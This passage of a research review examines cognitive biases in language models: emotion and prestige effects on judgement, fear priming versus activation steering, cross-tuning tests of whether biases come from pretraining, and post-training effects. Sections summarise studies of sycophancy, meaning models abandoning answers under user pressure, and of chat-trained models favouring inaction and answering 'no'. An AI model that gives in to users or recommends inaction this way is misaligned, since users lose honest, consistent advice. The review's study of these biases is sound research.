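A feeling can also affect judgement when it belongs to someone in the situation being judged. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) took 4,678 morally contested situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-5.1 rewrote each one twice, once with a positive emotion and once with a negative one. For example, someone buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting from a shelter, "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models, including GPT-5.1, rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7.

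A second test used claims about what people deserve, in groups of four that differ by a few words. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner on an anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. A group counts as reversed if adding the emotion made the unreasonable claims score higher than the reasonable ones. The table shows the average change in the first test and the share of reversed groups in the second.

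| Rater | Change, positive emotion | Change, negative emotion | Reversed, positive emotion | Reversed, negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen3 30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% | 4% |
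| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 | not tested | not tested |

Saim and Jiang's summary is that positive emotions raise acceptability and negative ones lower it. In the first test, only four of the seven models show both effects on average. The direction of the effect is more uniform for the claims about what people deserve. All seven models gave these claims lower ratings after a negative emotion, and all but Gemini 3 Flash gave them higher ratings after a positive one.

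The size of the shift depends heavily on model size. The eight-billion-parameter models from Alibaba and Meta shifted more like each other than like the larger models in their own families. In both families, the larger model also reversed far fewer judgements.

People did not show the pattern that the summary describes, but the human evidence is limited. Four people rated 100 of the situations, and their average ratings rose slightly after both kinds of emotion, though one person's ratings shifted in the direction of the emotion both times. The average ratings from Qwen3 30B and GPT-OSS 20B also rose after both kinds of emotion, so it is too early to conclude that no model responds as people do.

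Whether these shifts are biases depends on the emotion. The models judged actions more acceptable when remorse was added, even though remorse is a negative emotion, and less acceptable when relief was added. Both results make sense if the emotion is evidence about the person who acted. A person who feels remorse recognises that they did something wrong, while relief may suggest that they expected to get into trouble. A sensible judge might use the same information, just as a sensible guesser might use a number from a reliable source.

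### Sympathy and prestige

People tend to see a victim as a better person than someone to whom nothing bad has happened, which is called the virtuous-victim effect. One explanation is that thinking well of victims motivates others to help them and punish the offender. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested for the effect with a story about a student, Lucia, who lends her iPad to a classmate. The classmate returns the iPad in the control version and breaks it in the other. Five models rated Lucia's trustworthiness and moral character on nine-point scales, ten times per version.

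Lucia does nothing different in the two versions, but every model rated her more highly when she was a victim. The increase was 0.5 points for DeepSeek V3.1, 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.9 for ChatGPT 5 Instant, 1.4 for ChatGPT 5 Thinking and 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. People in an earlier experiment rated victims about 0.5 points higher. Models from all four developers therefore changed their ratings in the same direction as people, by about as much or more. But this comparison is based on one story. In a more serious one, about an assault, ChatGPT 5 Instant gave Lucia's counterpart the maximum score of 9 whether or not she was a victim, so being a victim could not raise her score, and Claude gave no usable answers about the victim.

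Liu also tested the halo effect, in which one attractive quality, here prestige, influences unrelated judgements. When an expert witness came from Ohio State instead of Yale, models rated a death sentence as 0.1 to 0.6 points more likely on a ten-point scale, while people rated it 1.5 points more likely. In a discrimination case, models ordered a prestigious company to pay 1.6 to 3 times as much as an ordinary one, while people ordered it to pay 3 times as much. Individual responses varied widely around the averages, however, and Gemini's awards in this case ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

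The defendant's occupation did not affect all the models in the same way. In a theft case, DeepSeek gave a doctor a sentence about a year longer than a receptionist's, while ChatGPT 5 Thinking and Gemini gave the doctor a slightly shorter one. People give the doctor about eight months more. The models agree on the direction of some effects of sympathy and prestige but not others. Even a shared effect may be reasonable, since a court might fairly expect more of a doctor who steals from patients.

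### Fear by instruction and fear by steering

In people, fear tends to make choices more cautious and anger tends to make them riskier. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tried to produce these shifts in reasoning models, mainly the small Qwen3 4B. The model chose between a sure sum and a gamble. With reasoning switched on and no added emotion, it nearly always took whichever option was worth more on average. If the choice were between $50 and a 60% chance of $92, for example, the gamble would be worth more, at $55.20 on average. The model also showed little loss aversion.

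Tak and colleagues added emotion in two ways. In priming, they prompted the model to pretend to be a person with a given feeling. In steering, they left the prompt unchanged and added a pattern of numbers associated with the emotion to the model's internal activations. When primed with fear, the model almost never gambled at any payoff tested, and when primed with anger, it gambled even when the sure sum was worth more. Steering pushed choices in the same directions but less strongly, and the model still gambled more often as the gamble improved.

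The gambles were worth at most about 15% more than the sure sum, so a frightened person might well refuse them all too. The models' written reasoning is stronger evidence that priming differs from human fear. In one example, the larger Qwen3 8B worked out that the user wanted it to act afraid, considered what a fearful person would do, and picked the safer option. Priming may therefore measure what a model has learned about how fear is supposed to affect people. Under steering, the written reasoning became agitated, and in the same example it became confused and repetitive.

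The direction of an emotion's effect can depend on how the emotion is induced. Sadness makes people less averse to gambles with unknown odds. Steering Qwen3 4B towards sadness had the same effect, but priming it by telling it to be sad made it slightly more averse. With priming alone, the model would have appeared to reverse the human pattern.

Emotions also shifted some social judgements as they do in people. Qwen3 4B assigned harsher punishments with added anger and gave away more money with added sadness, but neither emotion reliably affected how much it relied on stereotypes. With or without emotion, it set lower prices for selling an object than for buying it, whereas people usually ask more for something they own. Other reasoning models showed a similar reversal, which Tak and colleagues suggest may come from training models to be helpful and fair.

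Tests on Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 7B support some of these results in more than one model family. In the available comparisons between reasoning and non-reasoning models, reasoning generally made choices follow average payoffs much more closely. Without reasoning, choices often barely depended on payoffs, so emotions had less of a consistent preference to change. The effects of priming and steering varied in strength between models, and on one measure of risk-taking, priming affected Olmo 3 more clearly than steering did.

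None of these experiments tested the affect heuristic itself, because none had a model rate both the risks and the benefits of the same thing. Models could easily be given the 23 items that Finucane and colleagues used, but a negative correlation between the risk and benefit ratings would be weak evidence, because a model could have learned from people's opinions that pesticides are bad and solar power is good. A better test would add a sentence about benefits to a description of an invented technology and ask about its risks in a separate call. If the added sentence lowered the risk rating in models from several developers, those models would share the bias and not just people's opinions about familiar technologies.

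## Do the biases come from pretraining?

Pretraining probably shapes a language model's biases, but researchers don't yet know which part of pretraining is responsible. In the most direct experiment so far, models built on the same base model had somewhat more similar bias profiles than models tuned on the same instructions. Models built on different base models had different profiles, so pretraining can create differences between model families as well as similarities.

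Some biases are present before post-training. The base models in Owusu and Feldman's slot-machine test showed anchoring on nearly every question, and a base Llama model's responses expressed stronger feelings about wins than about losses. Pretraining and the models' design were therefore enough to produce those effects. Post-training could still overwrite them or add others, and a 2024 experiment found stronger biases after instruction tuning. To compare the two stages, researchers need to change one and hold the other fixed.

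### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak and colleagues did this with a method they call cross-tuning. They started with two base models (OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and T5-11B from Google) and two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Tulu-2, which OLMo's developers had used, consists of conversations between a user and an assistant. Flan, which Google had used for T5, covers more than 1,000 language tasks, with one instruction and one answer per example.

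The team tuned each base model separately on each dataset, using three random seeds per combination, for a total of 12 models. If biases come mainly from instruction data, OLMo and T5 should show similar biases after tuning on Flan. If pretraining is the main source, OLMo's biases should be similar whichever dataset it was tuned on.

Full training would have been expensive, so the team used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a smaller set of added ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, about the size of Tulu-2. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the resulting models improved at least 85% as much as the developers' own tuned versions.

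They then scored every model on the 30 biases in Malberg and colleagues' collection and on two more, the certainty effect and belief bias. The certainty effect is a preference for a sure outcome over an uncertain one that is worth more on average. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is rather than by its logic. This gave each model a vector of 32 bias scores. They also built a longer vector of 6,000 scores for each model, one for each of the 200 scenarios behind each of Malberg's 30 biases.

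### How much depends on the random seed

The seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the added weights. Neither should affect a model's judgement, but some biases varied a lot between runs. The three T5 versions tuned on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and +0.67 on in-group bias (favouritism towards one's own group). The three OLMo versions tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 on status quo bias. A researcher who trained only one model could have reported either a strong reversal or a clear human-like bias from the same training setup.

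Averaging the three runs gave a more stable profile. Across the 32 biases, the averages correlated with the scores of the developers' own tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Itzhak and colleagues call these correlations strong, but one set of scores accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other for OLMo, and a third for T5, even though each pair shared a base model and a source of instructions.

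### Do the profiles group by base model?

Itzhak and colleagues grouped the bias vectors by base model and, separately, by instruction dataset, then checked which grouping was tighter. Their main measure, the silhouette score, shows how much closer each model is to its own group than to the other group, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means equally close to both. They also used the Davies-Bouldin index, which compares the spread within groups with the distance between their centres; lower values are better.

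| How the models are grouped | Silhouette, 32 biases | Silhouette, 6,000 scenario scores | Davies-Bouldin, 32 biases | Davies-Bouldin, 6,000 scenario scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 2.036 | 2.456 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 2.648 | 2.869 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | 3.285 | 3.447 |
| By K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 | 1.850 | 2.340 |

Grouping models by base model works better than grouping them by instruction data on every measure, but the groups overlap heavily. With 32 biases, the average distance between two models' bias profiles is 1.183 when they share a base model and 1.327 when they don't, a difference of about 11%. Sharing instruction data brings profiles about 4% closer.

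The effect of the base model is weak but unlikely to be chance. When the team shuffled the group labels 100 times, the true base-model labels gave a better silhouette score than at least 95% of the shuffled ones. On the scenario scores, the true instruction labels did too, so instruction data also had a detectable effect. There, the silhouette score for the base-model labels was about twice that for the instruction labels, instead of nearly four times.

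K-means forms compact groups without any information about how the models were made. Itzhak and colleagues write that grouping by base model does better than K-means, but this depends on the measure. The two tie on silhouette for the 32 biases, and K-means does better on the Davies-Bouldin index at both levels of detail.

However, k-means also provides some of the best evidence that the biases come from pretraining. Without information about the models' origins, it sorted the scenario scores into two groups that matched the two base models with only two exceptions.

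### Some biases follow the instructions

The overall grouping hides large differences between biases. The table gives the average score over three seeds for five of them.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | +0.52 | +0.47 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| Hindsight bias | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.24 | +0.24 |
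| Loss aversion | +0.19 | −0.09 | +0.17 | −0.02 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | +0.28 | −0.19 | +0.09 |

Framing, belief bias and hindsight bias (the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were) depend on the base model and barely change with the instruction data. Loss aversion depends on the instruction data, since both models show it after training on Tulu-2 and neither does after training on Flan. Negativity bias (giving bad news too much weight) also seems to depend on the instruction data, though its scores varied widely between seeds.

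For 18 of the 32 biases, changing the base model moves the average score more than changing the instruction data does. Changing the instruction data moves it more for 13, and the two effects are equal for one. Many of these differences are too small to mean much, but the count fits poorly with the claim that instruction tuning makes only minor adjustments.

The framing result may also be partly due to the lighter training method. In the developers' own fully trained versions, the framing scores are +0.35 for OLMo and +0.44 for T5, so the large gap between the base models disappears. T5 might have acquired a strong framing effect from Flan if the experiment had let all its weights change or used all 15 million examples. LoRA may therefore have made pretraining look more important than it is in ordinary training. Belief bias is better evidence for pretraining, because the developers' versions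 differ even more, at −0.32 for OLMo and +0.50 for T5.

### What "pretraining" means in this experiment

Before tuning, neither OLMo (+0.04 on valid arguments) nor T5 (−0.03) showed much belief bias. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates a hidden bias that appears in the answers only after tuning. They did not measure that bias separately, so pretraining might instead affect how a model responds to tuning. The scores before tuning are also hard to interpret, because a model that can't follow a question will show little bias on it. T5 got only 23% on MMLU before tuning, and guessing among the four options would give 25%.

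OLMo and T5 also differ in size, architecture and training objective. OLMo learned to predict the next piece of text, while T5 learned to fill in missing passages and has separate networks for reading the input and writing the answer. Their biases might still have formed two groups if both models had trained on the same documents, so "pretraining" here means everything that went into the base model.

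In a smaller check that removes some of these differences, Itzhak and colleagues took six models that other groups had built from Mistral-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B. These two base models have similar designs, and both predict the next piece of text. The groups had tuned all the weights on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. On the scenario scores, the silhouette was 0.096 for grouping by base model, 0.014 for grouping by instruction data and −0.001 for random grouping. The result therefore doesn't depend on LoRA or on T5's unusual design.

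But there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect match with the base models would happen by chance one time in ten. Meta and Mistral haven't published their pretraining text, so nobody can connect the difference between the two groups to a difference in data. All four base models in the study date from 2019 to early 2024 and are small by 2026 standards, and none of the tuned versions had reasoning training.

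### Pretraining can make families differ

Shared pretraining text could give models similar biases, but cross-tuning suggests they may also differ. OLMo and T5 both showed a framing effect in the human direction, but OLMo's was about four times as strong. On belief bias, the two models moved in opposite directions. If these differences come from pretraining, showing that a bias originates there does not show that all model families share it.

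Similar differences appear in reward models, which score answers during preference training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), reward models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about individual agency, such as "choice", while those built on Llama favoured words about community, such as "families". Changing the source of the preference data made little difference. More data narrowed the gap, but one pair of models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preferences. These differences concern values rather than errors of judgement, but they show that two base models can respond differently to similar post-training.

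Even models with the same training text and design can differ in their biases. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ten versions of Pythia, an open research model, that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining. To measure social stereotyping, they checked whether each version gave a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence ("Italy is known for being full of lazy people") or to its opposite ("diligent people"). Across the ten versions, the share of stereotyped preferences had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point, but for stereotypes about physical appearance, the highest and lowest versions were 19 points apart.

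Itzhak and colleagues repeated the tuning with different seeds but had only one pretraining run for each base model. Some of the difference between OLMo and T5 could therefore be due to chance, since a second OLMo pretrained on the same text might have had a different pattern of biases.

### Biases during pretraining

Researchers can also test copies of a model saved at different points in its training, called checkpoints. If a bias appears during pretraining and then stays, later training is unlikely to be its origin. Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints for social stereotypes. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, with one billion weights, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and changed little afterwards, including during post-training.

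They also counted how often the relevant words appeared together in samples of the pretraining text. From early in training, models preferred the stereotype more strongly when its words appeared together more often than the words in the opposite sentence. Models could plausibly absorb stereotypes this way, but the explanation is harder to apply to anchoring, since no particular pair of words links a slot machine's number to Gandhi's age.

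Models also become sensitive to irrelevant wording early in training. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) tracked how often OLMo denied being conscious under five framings of the question. Before training, the highest and lowest rates of denial differed by 0.4 percentage points. From the first billion tokens onwards, the difference stayed between 32 and 50 points. A gain-loss framing effect might build on the same sensitivity, but the model would also have to respond in a consistent direction.

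*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open models for sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion without new evidence. Most of the models showed this tendency before post-training. Huang and Cai wrote a first verdict on a moral question into the conversation as if the model had given it, then had a user disagree. They measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral message.

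The base model's responses to pressure were a poor guide to which questions a released model gave in on. In six released models, they explained at most 15% of the variation that the base model's unpressured answers had left unexplained. A checkpoint taken after the model's own preference training explained 85% to 98% when the user stated an opposing opinion. A second model with the same base but different post-training explained at most 44%. Two assistants can therefore inherit a similar overall tendency to give in from a base model but give in on different questions.

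The cross-tuning results hint at the same pattern, because the base model's advantage over instruction data was smaller for individual scenarios than for whole biases. Pretraining may set the general strength of a bias, and later training may determine much of where it appears. But sycophancy involves social pressure, which post-training often targets directly, so models might respond differently to an irrelevant number.

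*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division in a simpler behaviour, the tendency to repeat one answer when many are equally good. Asked for a random popular butterfly, a tuned version of OLMo 3 always said "Monarch", and it usually gave the same answer in other settings, such as choosing a picture for an invitation. The paper calls a preference deep if it persists across settings and shallow if it disappears, as the model's preference for the number 42 did.

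Deep preferences appeared on 9.8% of 4,442 questions after pretraining and on 12.6% after all the later stages, while shallow preferences rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. The deepest preferences in the tuned model matched the base model's top answer 62% of the time, against 21% for the shallowest. A cognitive bias test that uses only one wording could likewise give the same result for a stable tendency from pretraining and for a reaction to that wording produced by later training.

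The boundary between pretraining and post-training is also becoming less clear. In OLMo 3, the extra rate at which the model gave in to an opposing opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps, soon after its developers began adding instruction examples late in pretraining. Dolma 1.7, a pretraining corpus for open models, contains material from Flan. A bias in a recent base model may therefore come from the kind of data that counts as post-training data in cross-tuning.

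### Changing the training text

To find out whether the pretraining text matters, researchers need to change it and keep the model's design the same. Yahia and colleagues could do this for stereotypes because *DataDecide* (2025) had released models trained on 25 versions of the pretraining data, with the same design and training settings. They compared the 25 models that each have one billion weights.

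The changes in data had small and inconsistent effects. In mixtures of two large web corpora, the share of stereotyped preferences on one test ranged from 61.0% to 63.5%, and a three-to-one mixture produced a higher share than either corpus alone. Removing Reddit reduced gender stereotypes on two tests, but raised race stereotypes on one and lowered them on the other. Keeping only the highest-rated documents increased stereotyping by 3.7 points for one corpus and decreased it by 1.9 points for another.

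These results suggest that ordinary variations in web text have little effect on a model's stereotypes. However, the corpora are similar, and Yahia and colleagues used only one pretraining run for each, so some of the differences are probably noise. They did not test cognitive biases.

A much smaller experiment comes closer to loss aversion. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, trained a transformer with about ten million weights on only arithmetic. Its training data was a million equations of the kind needed to value a gamble, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. In one version, all numbers in the range were equally common, while in another, probabilities and amounts of money appeared about as often as they do in real life, where small sums are much more common than large ones.

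The team then examined the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its input. In the version trained with realistic frequencies, the embeddings for money followed a curve like the one psychologists use for people, in which each extra unit matters less and losses weigh more than gains. Losses weighed about 1.4 times as much as gains, below the usual human estimate of 2.25. With equal frequencies, the curves looked less human. Both versions had the same design, so the difference came from the training data.

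A statistical model that used the realistic version's embeddings explained 70.8% of the variation in people's choices in a large set of gambles, compared with 31.6% for the difference in average payoffs. But the researchers fitted that model to the human choices, and the arithmetic model never chose a gamble itself. The version with equal frequencies did almost as well, at 69.3%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a language model gets its loss aversion from the frequency of numbers. It does show that a human-like pattern can come from pretraining data that contains no human judgements, so a bias that comes from pretraining isn't necessarily copied from biased people.

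### Tracing a bias to documents

Another approach is to trace biased answers back to training examples. Vo and colleagues searched OLMo 3's instruction data for examples that could explain 1,590 of its repeated answers, and found clear matches for only a small fraction. The search covered short factual choices, where the suspect answer is a word such as "Monarch". It wouldn't work for a tendency to drift towards any number in the prompt, because there would be no specific word to search for.

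Influence functions, a more general method, estimate how a model's predictions would change if its developer retrained it without one training example. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that studies of pretraining data have not checked whether the highest-ranked examples contain the property researchers care about. An example might rank highly because it shares some other feature with the question. For instance, if a search for the source of anchoring turned up pages about African countries, they might explain the model's information about the United Nations but not its response to an irrelevant number.

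Textbooks and papers that describe biases are a plausible source of them. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested whether GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B would copy loss aversion from text that described it as a bias. They gave the models research reviews estimating that losses weigh 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as much as equal gains, then offered the models coin-flip bets. When the reviews were detailed, higher estimates led the models to make more loss-averse choices.

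If the same thing happens during pretraining, research on human errors could help spread those errors to models. But in the experiment, the prompt contained the reports and an instruction to answer using only that information, so the models were expected to follow the reports. Pretraining on millions of documents, some of which explain how to avoid the bias, could have a different effect.

### An experiment that would isolate the text

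No published study appears to have changed the pretraining text of an ordinary language model, held everything else fixed and measured biases such as anchoring and framing. Itzhak and colleagues considered this design but rejected it as too expensive. Researchers would need to pretrain one architecture on several corpora of equal size, with several seeds for each, and then tune every model on the same instructions. They would test the models before and after tuning to see which biases had changed. Differences between corpora would need to be clearly larger than differences between seeds.

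The experiment could compare models pretrained on three corpora: ordinary web text, the same text without descriptions of psychology experiments, and a version that also removes many of the reviews, arguments and advice in which people make judgements. If models trained on the second corpus still showed anchoring, descriptions of anchoring would not be necessary to produce it. If the effect were just as strong in models trained on the third, it would be less likely to come from copying human judgements and more likely to come from the model's design or more general features of text.

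The *DataDecide* collection already includes some of the necessary models, with 14 sizes and three seeds for each of its 25 data recipes, so a researcher could run an anchoring test without pretraining anything. Small base models often can't answer long questions about workplace decisions, but the researcher could compare the probabilities they assign to a few candidate numbers, as Owusu and Feldman did.

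*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) mentions Talkie, a set of models that offers a sharper contrast. One model learned from text written before 1931, and another with the same architecture and training budget learned from modern web text. Tversky and Kahneman ran their experiments more than 40 years after the older text was written, so the first model can't have learned about them in pretraining. But old documents also contain scanning errors and cover different subjects, and either could cause a difference between the two models.

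Researchers could test the effect of reading about a bias with even less compute. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) fits many controlled experiments into a single pretraining run by adding different material for each one. They could use this method to add accounts of an invented bias, such as a finding that people give higher estimates after reading the word "copper", at several known frequencies. If the finished model then gave higher estimates after the word "copper", the accounts alone would have created the bias, because people don't have it.

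## Does post-training remove, amplify or reshape the biases?

Post-training can remove, amplify or reshape a model's biases, and the effect depends on the bias. OpenAI's models largely stopped making certain intuitive mistakes around the time ChatGPT came out. Instruction tuning strengthened belief bias in models from three developers, and chat training gave Llama a tendency to answer "no" that people don't have. Post-training can also make a model rely too much on information it previously relied on too little.

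### Trick questions before and after ChatGPT

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave 150 trick questions to people and to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. One question was how long a colony of bats takes to fill half a cave if it doubles in size every day and fills the whole cave in 60 days. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the right one is 59. The researchers wrote new versions of classic puzzles so that the models couldn't repeat answers from their training text.

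| | Correct | Intuitive mistake | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The smallest models rarely made intuitive mistakes, but only because they couldn't follow the questions. The mistakes became more common as the models grew, and GPT-3-davinci-003 made them more often than people did. ChatGPT rarely made them. The pattern was similar for 50 questions with a false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah). The share of correct answers rose from 18% for GPT-3-davinci-003 to 74% for ChatGPT-3.5 and 88% for ChatGPT-4.

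ChatGPT usually wrote out its working and GPT-3 did not, but this explains only part of the improvement. When Hagendorff and colleagues asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before and ChatGPT-4 still solved 88% of the puzzles, so training had also improved the models' immediate answers. GPT-3-davinci-003 could also learn to avoid the mistakes when the prompt included solved examples. Two examples raised its score from 2% to 92% on puzzles whose answer already appears in the question, but it needed 30 to reach 78% on the hardest type.

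These results don't show what post-training does to a base model, because GPT-3-davinci-003 had already undergone instruction tuning and RLHF. The mistakes disappeared between one post-trained model and the next, and OpenAI has not published enough detail to show why. Post-training isn't necessary to produce the mistakes. An earlier version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), included two base models from other developers. BLOOM gave intuitive answers 56% of the time and Meta's LLaMA 63%.

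Later results suggest the improvement doesn't extend to every bias. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini took a logic test on which people tend to look only for evidence that confirms a rule. They did better than people in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian, but they still showed signs of availability bias on questions about word frequency.

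A model can also replace human mistakes with different ones. On the classic tests in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, most wrong answers were not the ones the human bias predicts. GPT-3.5 had the highest share of human-like biased answers, at only 21.7%. Fewer intuitive mistakes are therefore good evidence of better judgement only if correct answers also increase, as they did for ChatGPT.

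### Decoys, certain prizes and believable conclusions

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested models for three biases before and after tuning. One was the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option changes the choice between two others. Suppose one phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, while another costs $350 and is rated 60. Nobody should want a third phone that costs $400 and is rated 50, because the $350 phone is both cheaper and better. But when the third phone is added, people choose the $350 phone more often.

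The test for the certainty effect had two versions. The first was a choice between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The second multiplied both chances by four, making it a choice between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The $4,000 gamble is worth more on average in both versions ($800 against $750, then $3,200 against $3,000), but people tend to choose it in the first and take the certain $3,000 in the second.

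Belief bias affects judgements of logic. The argument "All diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, since the transparent gems might all be rubies and emeralds. People often accept it anyway because they know the conclusion is true. The control version makes the same argument with invented words such as "zint" and "thade", so knowledge of the world can't affect the answer.

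For the decoy and certainty effects, the score is the share of times the model chose the option favoured by the bias, minus the share in the control version. For belief bias, it is the model's accuracy when common sense supported the logical answer, minus its accuracy when the words were invented.

| Model | Decoy favours the expensive option | Decoy favours the cheap option | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
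|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, base | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.04 |
| GPT-3, instruction-tuned | −0.13 | −0.08 | +0.24 | +0.19 | +0.55 |
| GPT-3, with RLHF | −0.02 | +0.08 | +0.67 | +0.21 | +0.65 |
| T5, base | +0.02 | −0.15 | +0.09 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| T5, tuned on Flan | −0.18 | +0.20 | +0.17 | +0.50 | +0.39 |
| Mistral, base | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | +0.24 | −0.03 | +0.29 | +0.26 | +0.31 |

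The certainty and belief scores rose in all three families, although T5's increase in the certainty score was not statistically significant. The decoy results are less consistent. Tuned T5 has a negative score for expensive decoys because it chose the more expensive product almost every time even without a decoy, which left little room for an increase.

Some of the apparent amplification may come from base models' difficulty with the questions. On the decoy test, base GPT-3 nearly always chose the last option listed, regardless of content. To make the format clearer, Itzhak and colleagues added examples of unrelated choices, such as one between a white and a black shirt. Base Mistral's certainty score then rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned model's score without examples. Tuning may therefore have brought out a bias that Mistral already had. This explanation doesn't cover every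 case, because the other base models' scores stayed low with examples.

The increase in GPT-3's certainty score from 0.24 to 0.67 suggests that RLHF can amplify a bias beyond what instruction tuning does, but OpenAI has not said exactly how the two versions differ. The T5 and Mistral comparisons are easier to interpret because the developers described the tuning. These comparisons show that instruction tuning alone can strengthen biases.

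Later training weakened some of these biases more than others. In a version of the test with one example in the prompt, GPT-4's certainty score was 0.20, compared with 0.43 for GPT-3 with RLHF, and its belief scores were also slightly lower. But its score for expensive decoys was 0.38, while the older model's was 0. GPT-3 with RLHF is the same davinci-003 model that made many intuitive mistakes on the trick questions, so early post-training produced a model with strong human-like biases.

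### A preference for doing nothing and saying "no"

Chat training seems to have created at least one bias in the moral advice models give. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, gave moral dilemmas to people and to post-trained models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. People often show omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would help more. The models showed it more strongly than people did.

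Most of the models, unlike people, also had a yes–no bias, a tendency to answer "no" whichever choice "no" stood for. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone whose roommate has a serious problem during an important call. One version of the question asks whether they should leave the call to help, and the other asks whether they should stay on the call rather than help. Answering "no" to both means recommending that they stay and then that they leave.

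Cheung and colleagues found the omission and yes–no biases in everyday dilemmas from Reddit as well as in unusual ones. They then compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to look for the source. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version showed both biases strongly, while the base model and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not.

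A base model might show little bias only because it answers poorly. Centaur had learned to answer experimental questions and still didn't show the biases, which suggests that they come from something specific to chatbot training. However, the comparison covers only one model family and doesn't show whether instruction examples or preference training was responsible. Raters who prefer cautious answers could plausibly have taught the chatbot to recommend inaction, but that wouldn't explain why it answers "no" when "no" means acting.

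The yes–no bias may not reflect the model's moral judgement at all. *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) describes it with a simple formula for the probability that a model recommends an option:

P = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here θ can be read as the model's underlying preference for the option, m as the effect of the wording, and s as a scale that controls how sharply preferences become choices. σ converts the result into a probability. Suppose a model slightly favours helping the roommate, with θ = 0.5, and that m and s are both 1. It recommends helping with probability σ(1.5), or 82%, when "no" means helping, and σ(−0.5), or 38%, when "no" means staying on the call. If θ were 3, the probabilities would be 98% and 88%, so the model would usually recommend helping with either wording.

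The wording has the same strength in both cases, but it reverses the advice only when the underlying preference is weak. Post-training could therefore make advice less consistent by increasing m or by weakening the preference. A test that uses only one wording can't separate these possibilities, and a tendency to say "no" could look like a moral view in its results.

### From too little weight to too much

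Another possibility is that post-training turns one error into its opposite. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The models came from four developers and had 4 to 12 billion weights. Some prompts first stated that either about 20% or about 80% of the texts in the study were AI-generated. These figures are base rates, which people often underweight, according to Tversky and Kahneman (1974).

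Bayes' rule shows how much the figure should matter to an ideal judge. The calculation is simplest in log-odds. The odds that a text is AI-generated are the probability that it is, divided by the probability that it isn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Bayes' rule then adds two terms:

log-odds after reading the text = log-odds from the base rate + log of the evidence ratio

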